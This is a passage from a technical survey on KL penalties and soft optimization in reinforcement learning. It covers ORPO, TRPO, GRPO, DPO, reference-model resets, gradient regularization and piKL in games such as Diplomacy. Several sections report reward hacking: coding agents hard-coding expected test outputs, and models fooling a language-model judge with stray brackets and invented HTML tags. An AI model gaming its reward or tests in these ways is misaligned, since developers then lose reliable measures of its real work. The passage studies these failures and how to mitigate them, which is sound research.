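Liu and colleagues also found that ORPO's discriminator gets too little training. In the traffic environment, the policy trained with ORPO spent about 0.04% of its time in state–action pairs that the base policy apparently never visits, where V could be arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues trained the discriminator much longer, which raised the total training time for glucose control from about 7 hours to about 37.

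The worst-case scores improved from −19,600 to −268 standard deviations in traffic and from −27.5 to −1.7 in glucose control. But the base policy's worst-case score is zero by definition, so in all five tasks the robust agents had a weaker guarantee than plain imitation. The researchers got positive worst-case scores, 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task, only when they assumed that V was a weighted sum of the proxy's features and trained a version of the agent for that case.

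Neither method was consistently better on the true reward. In glucose control (×10³), the robust agent scored −48.2 in these runs, against −49.7 for ORPO and −79.7 for the base policy. ORPO scored higher than the robust agent in traffic, tomato watering and language-model training. In the pandemic task, ORPO scored −12.84, below the base policy's −12.01, while the robust agent scored −11.01.

Both methods depend on r, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose it. In glucose control, their agent scored −48.2 when trained with r = 0.9 and −169.3 with r = 0.1. In the tomato task, they computed ORPO's weights from nine values of r, and all nine gave true rewards below 1, compared with 5.96 for the base policy. This conflicts with the original experiments, in which similar weights gave scores of about 8 to 8.6.

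They suggest estimating r from a sample of the base policy's behaviour for which experts supply the true reward. But suppose U has a variance of 1 and V equals U, except that a one-in-a-million disaster, independent of U, lowers V by 1,000,000. The true correlation is about 0.001. A few thousand labelled examples would almost certainly contain no disaster, so the estimate of r would be 1, which makes λ zero and removes the penalty.

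### When no penalty weight works

A penalty can make a good improvement score higher than both the base policy and a hack only if the hack is far enough from the base policy relative to its extra reward. Suppose the improvement adds 2 to the proxy at a distance of 4, and the hack adds 10 at a distance of 5. The improvement beats the base policy only if the penalty weight λ is below 0.5, and it beats the hack only if λ is above 8, so no weight lets it beat both.

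Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked how often this happens in four grid worlds. In each, they trained a safe policy as the reference, a hacking policy on the proxy and a good policy on the true reward. They then looked for any λ that ranked the good policy above the other two. They did this with both KL and the square root of chi-squared, and with two ways of adding randomness to the policies. The ranges below cover all four combinations.

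| Grid world | Share of 10 runs with a suitable λ |
|---|---|
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0% |
| Tomato Watering | 0–30% |
| Box Moving | 0–60% |
| Absent Supervisor | 40–100% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent gains 1 point per step for each diamond and loses 1 for each rock. If it flips a switch, the proxy gives 10 points for each rock instead. This hack earns so much proxy reward that any weight large enough to rule it out also rules out the good policy.

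The researchers compared finished policies and did not train any with ORPO. Training might have found a safe improvement between the reference policy and the good policy. A large enough λ still prevents the hack, but it also prevents the improvement. The result also depends on the reference policy. In the original tomato experiment, the reference was a good policy that took a random action 10% of the time, so a large improvement was possible close to it.

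Their own method uses no distance penalty. Each time the agent gets a surprising reward, the program trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both by the agent's current estimate of reward and discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores lower. Agents trained this way did about as well as agents trained on the true reward in the four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks. The method needs initial data free of hacks, and it wouldn't stop the CoastRunners boat from circling, because the agent's learned estimate of reward already includes the reward for boosts.

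### Agents with tools and long episodes

Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of distance to differ once developers train language models on long conversations and tool use, where early actions affect later states. None of the experiments above tested this. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes coding agents that write the expected test outputs directly into a program or exploit quirks of the test environment. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures similar exploits in multi-step tasks with tools.

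For such agents, as in quantilal control, the definition of a state matters a great deal. If the state records only whether the tests pass, a program with hard-coded answers looks the same as a real solution. If the state is the whole transcript, including the tools' replies, each state has only one possible history. The discounted total KL divergence between actions then equals the KL divergence between the occupancy measures, so measuring states adds nothing to a limit on total action divergence. A useful description lies between these extremes, and might record which files the agent changed and which permissions it used, but not the wording of its commands.

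Long tasks also make it harder to tell success from misbehaviour. If the base model never visits states where a certain kind of project is finished or states where the monitoring system is disabled, Theorem 5.1 covers neither, and an accurate discriminator would assign both an unlimited penalty.

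## KL penalties in language-model training: stability, safety and the reference model

Developers add KL terms to language-model training to keep each update small, to keep the model near a trusted reference when they distrust the reward, or to preserve abilities the model already has. The formulas look nearly identical, so it is easy to assume that a term provides protection that it doesn't.

| Purpose | Distance measured from | Does that point move? | What counts as success |
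|---|---|---|---|
| Keep updates stable | The policy just before the update | Yes, at every update | The reward given to the system doesn't fall |
| Guard against a flawed reward | A reference model whose behaviour people trust | No | True utility V doesn't fall as the proxy U rises |
| Preserve fluency, variety and earlier skills | A model that has these qualities | It can, if each new reference still has them | Text stays fluent and varied, and scores on earlier tasks hold up |

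Only guarding against a flawed reward is soft optimization.

### Keeping updates small

A training program uses samples from the current policy to estimate how a change would affect reward. The estimate becomes unreliable as the new policy moves away from the one that produced the samples. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced the algorithm TRPO, proves a limit on the resulting error:

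reward of new policy ≥ estimated reward − C × (largest KL(old ‖ new) in any state), where C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest amount by which any action's expected reward differs from the old policy's average in the same state, and γ is the discount factor. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) explains that a policy that maximizes the right-hand side can't do worse than the old one. But with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600, so a divergence of 0.001 nats gives a penalty of about 40 units of reward. TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on KL, which allows larger steps.

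This guarantee applies only to the reward the program receives. If that reward is a flawed proxy, TRPO makes U rise more steadily but guarantees nothing about V.

PPO, its successor, usually works with the probability ratio directly. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), it changes the objective to discourage ratios far from 1. With the common setting of 0.2, making an action more than 1.2 times as likely as it was before the update does not improve the objective any further. This *clipping* resembles a quantilizer's cap, but the base changes after every round, so 76 rounds of increases by a factor of 1.2 can turn a one-in-a-million action into a near certainty.

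### One objective, two distances

Much recent training uses GRPO, a variant of PPO. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses and scores each one by its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. The standard objective clips the probability ratio between the current policy and the policy that generated the samples, and subtracts a penalty for KL divergence from a reference model.

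*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) treats these distances separately. The developers vary the strength of the reference penalty by domain. They also discard low-scoring samples when the current policy has moved too far from the one that generated them. This filter makes training more stable, but it does not limit how far the model ends up from the reference.

Other papers do not separate these purposes. *ReviewGuard* (2026), on training a model to review scientific papers, freezes the reference to preserve the model's existing capabilities and uses the same KL term to prevent over-optimization. *DeepTool* (2026) sets its KL coefficient to zero and describes clipping as a way to prevent excessive deviation from the reference policy, but clipping limits only how far the model moves from the policy that generated the latest samples.

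A model can also stay fluent for reasons unrelated to the penalty. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) trained a Norwegian language model with rewards from another model that wrote poor Norwegian. They included a KL penalty to discourage reward hacking. Five native speakers preferred the resulting model to one trained to imitate machine-translated answers in 67.5% of comparisons, counting ties as half. An automatic fluency score stayed near 93% after the first 50 training steps. Samuel and colleagues credit this to training the model only on its own samples, which were already fluent. The score is good evidence that the model stayed fluent but doesn't show whether the judge's other errors harmed the answers.

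### How a tiny penalty can preserve variety but not safety

Suppose a coding model earns a reward of 1 when its program passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise. Of the programs the reference model writes, 10% are correct and 0.1% are incorrect but still pass the tests. Every policy that always passes earns the same expected reward, even if all its programs are incorrect.

Any positive KL penalty breaks this tie. As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference model restricted to programs that pass, and about 1% of the programs it writes fool the tests. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the KL term as implicitly selecting this policy. A quantilizer with q = 0.101 gives the same policy, which keeps the reference model's variety among passing programs and makes none of them more than 9.9 times as likely as under the reference model.

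But the preference for this policy is very weak when β is small. Always fooling the tests puts the model 6.9 nats from the reference, compared with 2.3 for the selected policy. At β = 0.001, the difference costs less than 0.005 of a point. If the correct programs failed the tests even 1% of the time because of some quirk, fooling the tests would score higher. (GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes the exact figures.)

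The result also depends on how hard the problem is. If the reference model writes a correct program once in a million attempts and an incorrect program that passes the tests once in a thousand, the policy restricted to passing programs writes an incorrect one 99.9% of the time.

### Resetting the reference

In long training runs, developers often replace the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports doing this every 400 steps during the 10,400-step training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with a KL coefficient of 0.001. The developers expected the model to move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and updated the reference to balance exploration against stability.

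After a reset of the reference model, the penalty no longer guards against the original reward's errors. It limits only how far the policy has moved since the latest reset, much as TRPO limits how far the policy moves in each update. Ten stages limited to 5 nats each can leave the policy more than 50 nats from the original model, because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

Suppose the original model would write a certain exploit with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which in practice means never.

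| Stage | Probability of the exploit | KL from the previous stage | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 4.97 nats | 4.97 nats |
| 2 | 90% | 4.44 nats | About 900 nats |
| 3 | 100% | 0.11 nats | 1,000 nats |

A 5-nat limit with a fixed reference would have held the exploit's probability to about 0.5%, but with resets the model uses the exploit every time after three stages, with seven stages left. The final distance from the original reference can be made arbitrarily large by starting with a rarer exploit.

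Resetting the reference model also weakens a KL *penalty*. If training reached the best policy before each reset, each stage would multiply the reference model's probabilities by exp(U/β), so i stages would have the same effect as one stage with a penalty coefficient of β/i. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 26 stages would reduce the effective coefficient from 0.001 to about 0.00004.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), an NVIDIA report, gives a practical reason for resetting the reference model. As training progressed, the KL term increasingly dominated the objective and the updates shrank. The developers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight runs with a β of 0.0001, and replaced the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving. They did this once after scores on competitive programming problems dropped sharply, and the scores then recovered. On average, the final model scored 14.7% higher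 than the starting model in mathematics and 13.9% higher in coding.

A sudden spike in KL was sometimes the sign of trouble. Resetting the reference model is a sensible way to keep training stable, because it lets learning resume. But if the designer is worried about a flawed reward, the spike is also a warning that the model has left familiar behaviour, and the reset erases that warning by returning the measured KL to zero.

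Resets can nevertheless improve true performance. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a large reward model in place of human judgement. The table shows how often the large reward model scored the trained model's summary above a reference summary.

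| Model | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Lowering β alone did not match these gains on the Pythia 1B model, so the weaker penalty can't be the whole explanation. Ackermann and colleagues found that late in each stage, after the reward had levelled off, the training reward model became more accurate on the policy's text, so the next stage started with a more reliable proxy. This is a benefit, but an average win rate would barely change if one response in a million were disastrous.

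### Preference training with and without a reference

Developers can also train on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the best-known method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO. It starts from the formula for exponential reweighting, which gives U(a) = β × ln(π(a)/b(a)) + β × ln Z. A standard model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, says that a person prefers response w to response l with probability σ(U(w) − U(l)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Subtracting one reward from the other cancels ln Z. Training then minimizes

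loss = −ln σ( β × ln(π(w)/b(w)) − β × ln(π(l)/b(l)) ),

averaged over pairs in which people preferred w.

DPO uses the reference b only for the probabilities it gives to the two responses in each pair, and never samples from the new policy to check how far it has moved elsewhere. Suppose β is 0.1, and training halves the preferred response's probability and divides the rejected one's by 100. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52, although both responses have become less likely. Their lost probability goes to other responses, which may not appear in the data.

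Resetting the reference model matters less in DPO than in GRPO. In the Reddit experiment, periodic resets changed DPO's win rates by less than two percentage points in either direction.

Two methods from 2024 drop the reference altogether. Meng, Xia and Chen's *SimPO* replaces each log ratio with the response's average log-probability per token and requires the preferred response to win by a set margin:

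loss = −ln σ( β × (average ln π per token of w − average ln π per token of l) − margin ).

SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which a language model judges responses. Meng and colleagues also found that the trained models stayed fairly close to their starting points. They attribute this to a small learning rate, varied training data and language models' ability to learn new material without forgetting the old.

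*ORPO*, by Hong, Lee and Thorne, combines preference training with ordinary imitation. The imitation term in its loss raises the probability of the preferred response, as supervised training does. A second term compares the odds of the preferred and rejected responses, where the odds are p/(1 − p) and p is the response's per-token probability. The imitation term keeps the model near the preferred examples, so training can't lower the loss by making both responses rare. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 12.2% on AlpacaEval 2, ahead of some 13-billion-parameter chat models.

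These results are good evidence that preference training doesn't need a reference model to score well on benchmarks. However, a small learning rate and broad data are training choices that don't constrain the final policy directly. Developers who train for longer or on narrower data can lose the protection these choices provide, even if the loss function stays the same.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) keeps the reference and makes it more restrictive. It replaces the log ratio in DPO with

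π(a)/b(a) + ln(π(a)/b(a)),

which corresponds to a penalty combining KL with chi-squared divergence. Suppose one response has the same probability as under b, and another has a reward higher by 10β. The KL penalty alone makes the better-scoring response about 22,000 times as likely as before. With the combined penalty, it becomes only 8.8 times as likely.

The change also improves the guarantee. Huang and colleagues prove that the method can compete with any policy that the preference data cover well. DPO's guarantee depends on how well the data cover every policy that training might produce, which is a much harder condition to meet. The theory still assumes that the comparisons reflect what the designers want and that the model can represent a suitable policy.

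### Reasoning training without a KL penalty

Developers have moved furthest from the reference model when training on problems whose answers a program can check. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, explains why. Ordinary preference training aims to adjust a model without moving it far from where it began, but a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to change a great deal. *DAPO* therefore treats the KL penalty as unnecessary and removes it. It also replaces the learned reward model with a check of the final answer, because learned rewards often lead to reward hacking.

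DAPO scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 47% for an earlier DeepSeek model trained from the same base for twice as many steps. Its developers list the gain from each of five changes, starting from a GRPO baseline that scored 30%. Removing the KL penalty is not one of the five, so the result shows that training can succeed without it but not that removing it helped.

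*UloRL* (2025), which trains models on very long outputs, follows DAPO in removing the KL penalty. *DeepTool* sets the penalty's coefficient to zero for a model that uses tools, and *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) reports using no KL penalty for agents that work in a computer terminal. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo also dropped it, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none.

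Another reason to drop the KL penalty is that PPO usually subtracts it from the reward at every token, so longer responses accumulate a larger penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that this may discourage the long reasoning that developers want. GRPO avoids the problem by adding the KL term directly to its objective.

Some of the penalty's poor reputation may come from the way programs estimate it. They can't sum over every possible response, so many compute r − ln r − 1 for each sampled token, where r is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current policy. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the current policy gives it 0.0001, the estimate is about 992. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that such tokens can produce huge, noisy updates when an older version of the policy generated the samples. The paper corrects the estimate's bias by multiplying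 it by the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older version. Experiments with the uncorrected estimate may therefore understate what a KL penalty can do.

NVIDIA's developers give a different reason for keeping a small KL penalty. Without one, their model's outputs quickly became less varied, leaving GRPO too few differences between responses to learn from. Either a β of 0.0001 or DAPO's looser upper clipping limit reduced the problem, and they used both. They suggest that dropping the penalty suits base models with no earlier instruction training, whereas their model could already reason coherently. DAPO started from a base model, so the two reports may not conflict.

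*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) reports another loss of breadth, in a model trained to judge responses. When the KL coefficient was too low, the model tended to collapse on a few benchmark subsets, such as chat, and became biased toward some other domains.

None of these arguments for keeping or dropping the KL penalty settles whether the reward is safe to maximize. Checking answers removes the errors of a learned judge, but a coding agent can still write the expected test outputs into its program. This kind of exploit is easier for agents with tools than for models solving mathematics problems.

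DeepSeek-R1's training shows how little a weak KL penalty helps once the reward is exploitable. The last stage kept most settings from the earlier one, which used a KL coefficient of 0.001 and updated the reference model every 400 steps. Longer training on rewards from learned preference models could still lead to reward hacking, so DeepSeek limited the hacking by using those rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

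### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann and colleagues propose a replacement for the KL penalty that doesn't tie the model to a reference. They argue that reward hacks are often found at sharp peaks in the proxy score, where a small change in the output changes the score a lot. For instance, a language-model judge might give a wrong answer full marks only when the answer has certain formatting. If true quality changes smoothly, such a peak must be partly an error in the proxy.

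Their method, *gradient regularization*, maximizes

expected U − w × (size of the gradient of expected U)².

The gradient measures how strongly expected reward responds to changes in the model's parameters, and w sets the strength of the penalty. To apply the penalty, the program calculates the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, calculates the gradient again and compares the two. In one experiment, this increased the time for each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which matters little when generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds.

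The researchers compared the methods on general instructions, using a learned reward model, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For GSM8K they used either a rule that checked the answer and its format or a small language model judge that saw the correct answer but could still make mistakes.

| Method | Instructions, 3B: win rate | GSM8K, rule, 0.5B: accuracy | GSM8K, rule, 1.5B: accuracy | GSM8K, judge, 0.5B: accuracy | GSM8K, judge, 1.5B: accuracy |
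|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 44.2% | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 59.2% | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The KL results fit the argument for dropping the penalty when a rule checks the answer. With the rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and did not help the larger one. When a language model judged the answers instead, removing the penalty reduced the larger model's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. Models trained without the penalty had learned to fool the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags.

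Gradient regularization did best in every column. It also outperformed KL when the researchers repeated the instruction experiment with weaker reward models, though reference resets did slightly better with the most accurate one.

Ackermann and colleagues report a subtler failure on MATH, a harder set of problems, where a rule alone determined the reward. Between 250 and 1,000 training steps, accuracy on the hardest fifth of the questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3% without regularization, but rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with it. They describe the drop as reward hacking, in which the model concentrates on easy questions. But a correct answer to a hard question earned the same reward as any other, so neglecting hard questions looks more like a failure of training than an exploit of the rule.

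The theory behind the method is weaker than the experimental evidence. It assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas language models choose discrete tokens. It also assumes that similar outputs have similar true value, but one wrong digit can ruin a calculation. The researchers acknowledge that the proxy might have a broad, flat region where it is wrong. Gradient regularization could then steer the model into that region, and the falling gradient would look like a good sign. They saw no such case, but their models had at most three billion parameters.

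Without a reference, the method also has no quantilizer-style limit on rare harm, and it helps only if the harmful errors are sharp.

### Penalizing only suspicious samples

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) keeps the KL penalty but applies it only to some images. The models it trains generate images from text, and a proxy might measure only whether the image contains the requested words. Training hard on that proxy produces legible words in noisy images with blurred backgrounds. Penalizing every image reduces the damage but also slows learning on images whose scores are accurate.

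GARDO identifies images that the proxy ranks much higher than other scoring models do. An image's uncertainty score is the share of the batch it outscores on the proxy, minus the average share it outscores on two auxiliary models. For example, an image that outscores 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 30% and 40% on the auxiliary models gets a score of 0.95 − 0.35, or 0.60. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the images with the highest uncertainty, about 10% of the total.

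The method also resets the reference model whenever KL passes a threshold or after a set number of steps. A third component gives extra weight to good images that differ from others for the same prompt.

He and colleagues trained one model to render text and another to follow prompts about the number, position and attributes of objects. The table shows each task's proxy score, a separate estimate of human preference called HPSv3, and a measure of variety.

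| Method | Text: proxy | Text: HPSv3 | Text: variety | Objects: proxy | Objects: HPSv3 | Objects: variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, KL on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO nearly matched the unpenalized model on both proxies and avoided most of that model's loss of quality. On the object task, though, it had a lower HPSv3 score than both the original model and the model with a KL penalty on every image. Without the extra weight for variety, the score was lower still, at 8.61. Selective penalties therefore improved the trade-off between proxy score and quality but did not remove it.

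Two of the paper's other quality measures are less independent than HPSv3, because GARDO uses the models behind them to decide which images to penalize. The KL comparison is also inexact, because the model with KL on every image used a β of 0.01 and a simpler way of scaling rewards, while GARDO used a β of 0.04.

Letting the model move away from the reference produced new abilities. After training on prompts with one to nine objects, a model trained with GARDO drew exactly ten objects 38% of the time, compared with 1% for the original model, 9% for GRPO with a β of 0.04 and 28% with no penalty. A strong penalty on every image would have prevented much of this improvement.

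But the method protects only against errors that the auxiliary models detect. If they make the same error as the proxy, a bad image gets a low uncertainty score and no penalty. Because the reference model moves, there is then no fixed limit on how common such images can become.

Designers concerned mainly with variety can also restrict which parts of an image model change. Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *iADD*, note that a model's images can become cartoonish and over-saturated as its reward rises. Such a model starts from random noise and removes it in many steps. Their method first trains only a few of the early steps and gradually includes more, on the theory that changing fewer steps preserves more of the original variety.

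## Planning that stays close to human play in games

A KL penalty can help even when the score is exactly right. In games among several people, the rules define the score, but what a move earns depends on how the other players respond.

Many game-playing programs learn by *self-play*, practising against copies of themselves. This works well in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that sound self-play methods for such games converge on a strategy that, in a balanced game, doesn't lose on average to any opponent. This guarantee doesn't hold in games that involve cooperation, even with unlimited computing power, because many conventions may work and people use only a few of them. For example, an agent that learned to cooperate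 by talking to copies of itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the conventions of human drivers. But pure imitation tends to produce weak players. The version of the chess program Maia trained to imitate players rated 1900 to 1999 is hundreds of rating points weaker than they are. The paper's method, piKL, adds planning to an imitator.

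### How piKL chooses a move

In a game where everyone moves at once, piKL works as follows:

1. Train a network on human games to predict each player's next move. This *anchor policy* is the base distribution b.
2. In the current position, sample up to 30 likely moves for each player from b.
3. Use a second network to estimate how good each combination of moves is for each player.
4. For each player, find every move's average value against the moves the others have chosen so far. Then apply exponential reweighting, with probability proportional to b(a) × exp(average value/λ).
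5. Repeat this several hundred times and average the resulting policies.

Here λ is the KL penalty weight, written as β in earlier formulas. The method predicts the other players' moves and chooses the agent's own move in the same calculation.

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each must pull over to one side. The score is 1 if both pull to their left, where the verge is wider, 0.9 if both pull to their right, and 0 otherwise. People pull right 90% of the time. Against a human driver, pulling right is worth 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and pulling left is worth 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the reweighted values are

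- right: 0.9 × exp(0.81/0.5) ≈ 4.55;
- left: 0.1 × exp(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.12.

The agent therefore pulls right 97.4% of the time. If the other driver reasons the same way, repeating the step brings both to 98.1%.

Paired with a real person, this agent averages about 0.80, compared with 0.74 for an exact imitator. A self-play agent that had settled on pulling left would average 0.10, even though left is the better convention if everyone follows it. The penalty must be strong enough to rule out that convention. At λ = 0.1, two planners that each expect the other to pull left will keep pulling left. At λ = 0.5, an agent that expected everyone to pull left would still pull right 55% of the time, and further repetitions would lead back to the human convention of pulling right.

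Jacob and colleagues also prove that, after many repetitions, the agent's KL divergence from the anchor is at most the largest possible reward divided by λ. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the limit is 10 nats at λ = 0.1 and 1,000 nats at λ = 0.001. A limit of 1,000 nats allows almost any behaviour to which b gives some probability.

### Chess and Go

Chess and Go players take turns, so Jacob and colleagues used *Monte Carlo tree search*, a standard method that explores one line of play at a time. It favours moves that have scored well and moves to which a policy network assigns high probability. Earlier researchers had shown that this search approximately maximizes expected value minus a KL penalty, with the divergence measured in the opposite order, KL(b ‖ π). The parameter c controls how strongly the policy network guides the search.

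The researchers used networks trained on human games and searched 50 simulated lines per move. The table shows how often the program's first choice matched the human move and how often the program beat the same network without search. The chess moves came from players rated 1900 to 1999, and the Go moves from professionals. Draws count as half a win.

| Pull toward human play (c) | Chess: moves matched | Chess: win rate | Go: moves matched | Go: win rate |
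|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

Over most of this range, planning made the program both stronger and more human-like. Jacob and colleagues suggest that strong players plan ahead, so a model of them has to plan too. Consistent with this, search improved prediction for players rated 1900 to 1999 by 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games and by about 2 points in the slowest games, where people had more time to think. For players rated 1100 to 1199, the best setting improved it by only 0.2 points.

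A program can play well without playing like a human. Versions of KataGo, a leading Go program, matched only 35% to 43% of the professionals' moves. The researchers didn't test their own programs against people in either game.

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) also combines a fixed model of human play with an engine's search. A small network learns to adjust the human model's probabilities using the search results, and before training the combined program is identical to the human model. Based on comparisons, Carlson attributes the program's better predictions of expert play to the search rather than to additional data, and the result also held in Go. For chess players rated below 2500, search results were not available and the program only matched the accuracy of the human model, Maia-3.

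### Hanabi

Hanabi is a fully cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and share a score of up to 25. Jacob and colleagues trained an imitator on about 236,000 two-player games. It predicted 63.6% of human moves, but two copies playing together averaged only 8.8 points. With planning and no penalty, the pair averaged 20.2, but the planner predicted just 25.3% of human moves. At λ = 2, the pair averaged 21.6 points and the planner predicted 62.4% of human moves, so it gained most of the available strength with little loss of accuracy. (The larger λ partly reflects Hanabi's wider range of scores.)

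These scores come from programs paired with each other. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports two large experiments with human players, in which an extended method, piKL3, did better than an agent trained to be the best partner for a plain imitator. The main limitation of piKL3 is its need for a large amount of human data. In the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), agents trained with zero weight on human data coordinated much worse with programs built to play like people.

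### Diplomacy without messages

In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres. They write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can support another player's unit, so players need allies even though only one can win. In the *no-press* version, players can't send messages, so they have to signal through their orders. If nobody wins outright, a player's score is the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of all the players' squares. The average score is one-seventh, or 14.3%.

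Jacob and colleagues played one piKL agent against six copies of the imitator.

| Penalty weight λ | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% |
| No penalty | 46.5% |

At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitator and played much better. At λ = 0.001, it scored higher than the search without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6% more accurately. Unlike in chess and Go, no setting of λ clearly predicted people better than imitation did.

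A mild penalty thus improved the score itself. The evidence was weaker when the researchers drew all seven players at random from a varied pool of programs. In those games, piKL averaged 32.9% and the best search without a penalty averaged 31.3%, a gap that could be due to chance.

### A range of λ values

A single λ models every player as equally likely to depart from typical human play. Bakhtin and colleagues instead draw a λ for each player in each round of planning, usually from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with equal odds. The predictions therefore cover both players who follow common habits and players who look hard for the best move.

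The agent, Diplodocus, then chooses its own move using the lowest KL-penalty weight, 0.0001, except on the first turn. At that weight, one extra percentage point of expected score multiplies a move's odds by e¹⁰⁰, so the agent practically maximizes expected score over the moves it considers. Human play mainly affects which moves it considers and how it expects others to play.

Bakhtin and colleagues also used this planning method during self-play, with an anchor policy trained on about 46,000 online games. They kept the anchor fixed throughout, unlike developers who reset the reference model. The self-play training was essential, since the method barely improved on search without a penalty when they used it only during play, with networks trained by imitation.

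Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Diplodocus-Low had trained with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1. The other programs were BRBot, trained to play as well as possible against pure imitators, and DORA, which had learned by self-play without human data. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The table ranks all players with at least five games by a rating that adjusts for their opponents' strength.

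| Player | Rank out of 43 | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Highest-rated person | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

DORA's result shows how poorly self-play conventions can work with people. The same training method had produced superhuman play in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but here DORA scored slightly below an equal share. One expert who reviewed its games thought it predicted people's moves poorly. As Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to play as if Russia wouldn't attack.

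The margins are one standard error, and Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. In a separate test against programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, and BRBot scored 18%. That test probably favoured Diplodocus, because five of the eight programs in the pool used the same planning method.

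Three experts also judged the games without knowing which program was which. Each named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, the most human-like and the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which version. One expert called Diplodocus-Low "very weak".

### Cicero

In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (*Science*, 2022), Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues extended this work to the full game, in which players talk privately with each other. Their agent, Cicero, wrote messages with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model and planned moves with a version of piKL.

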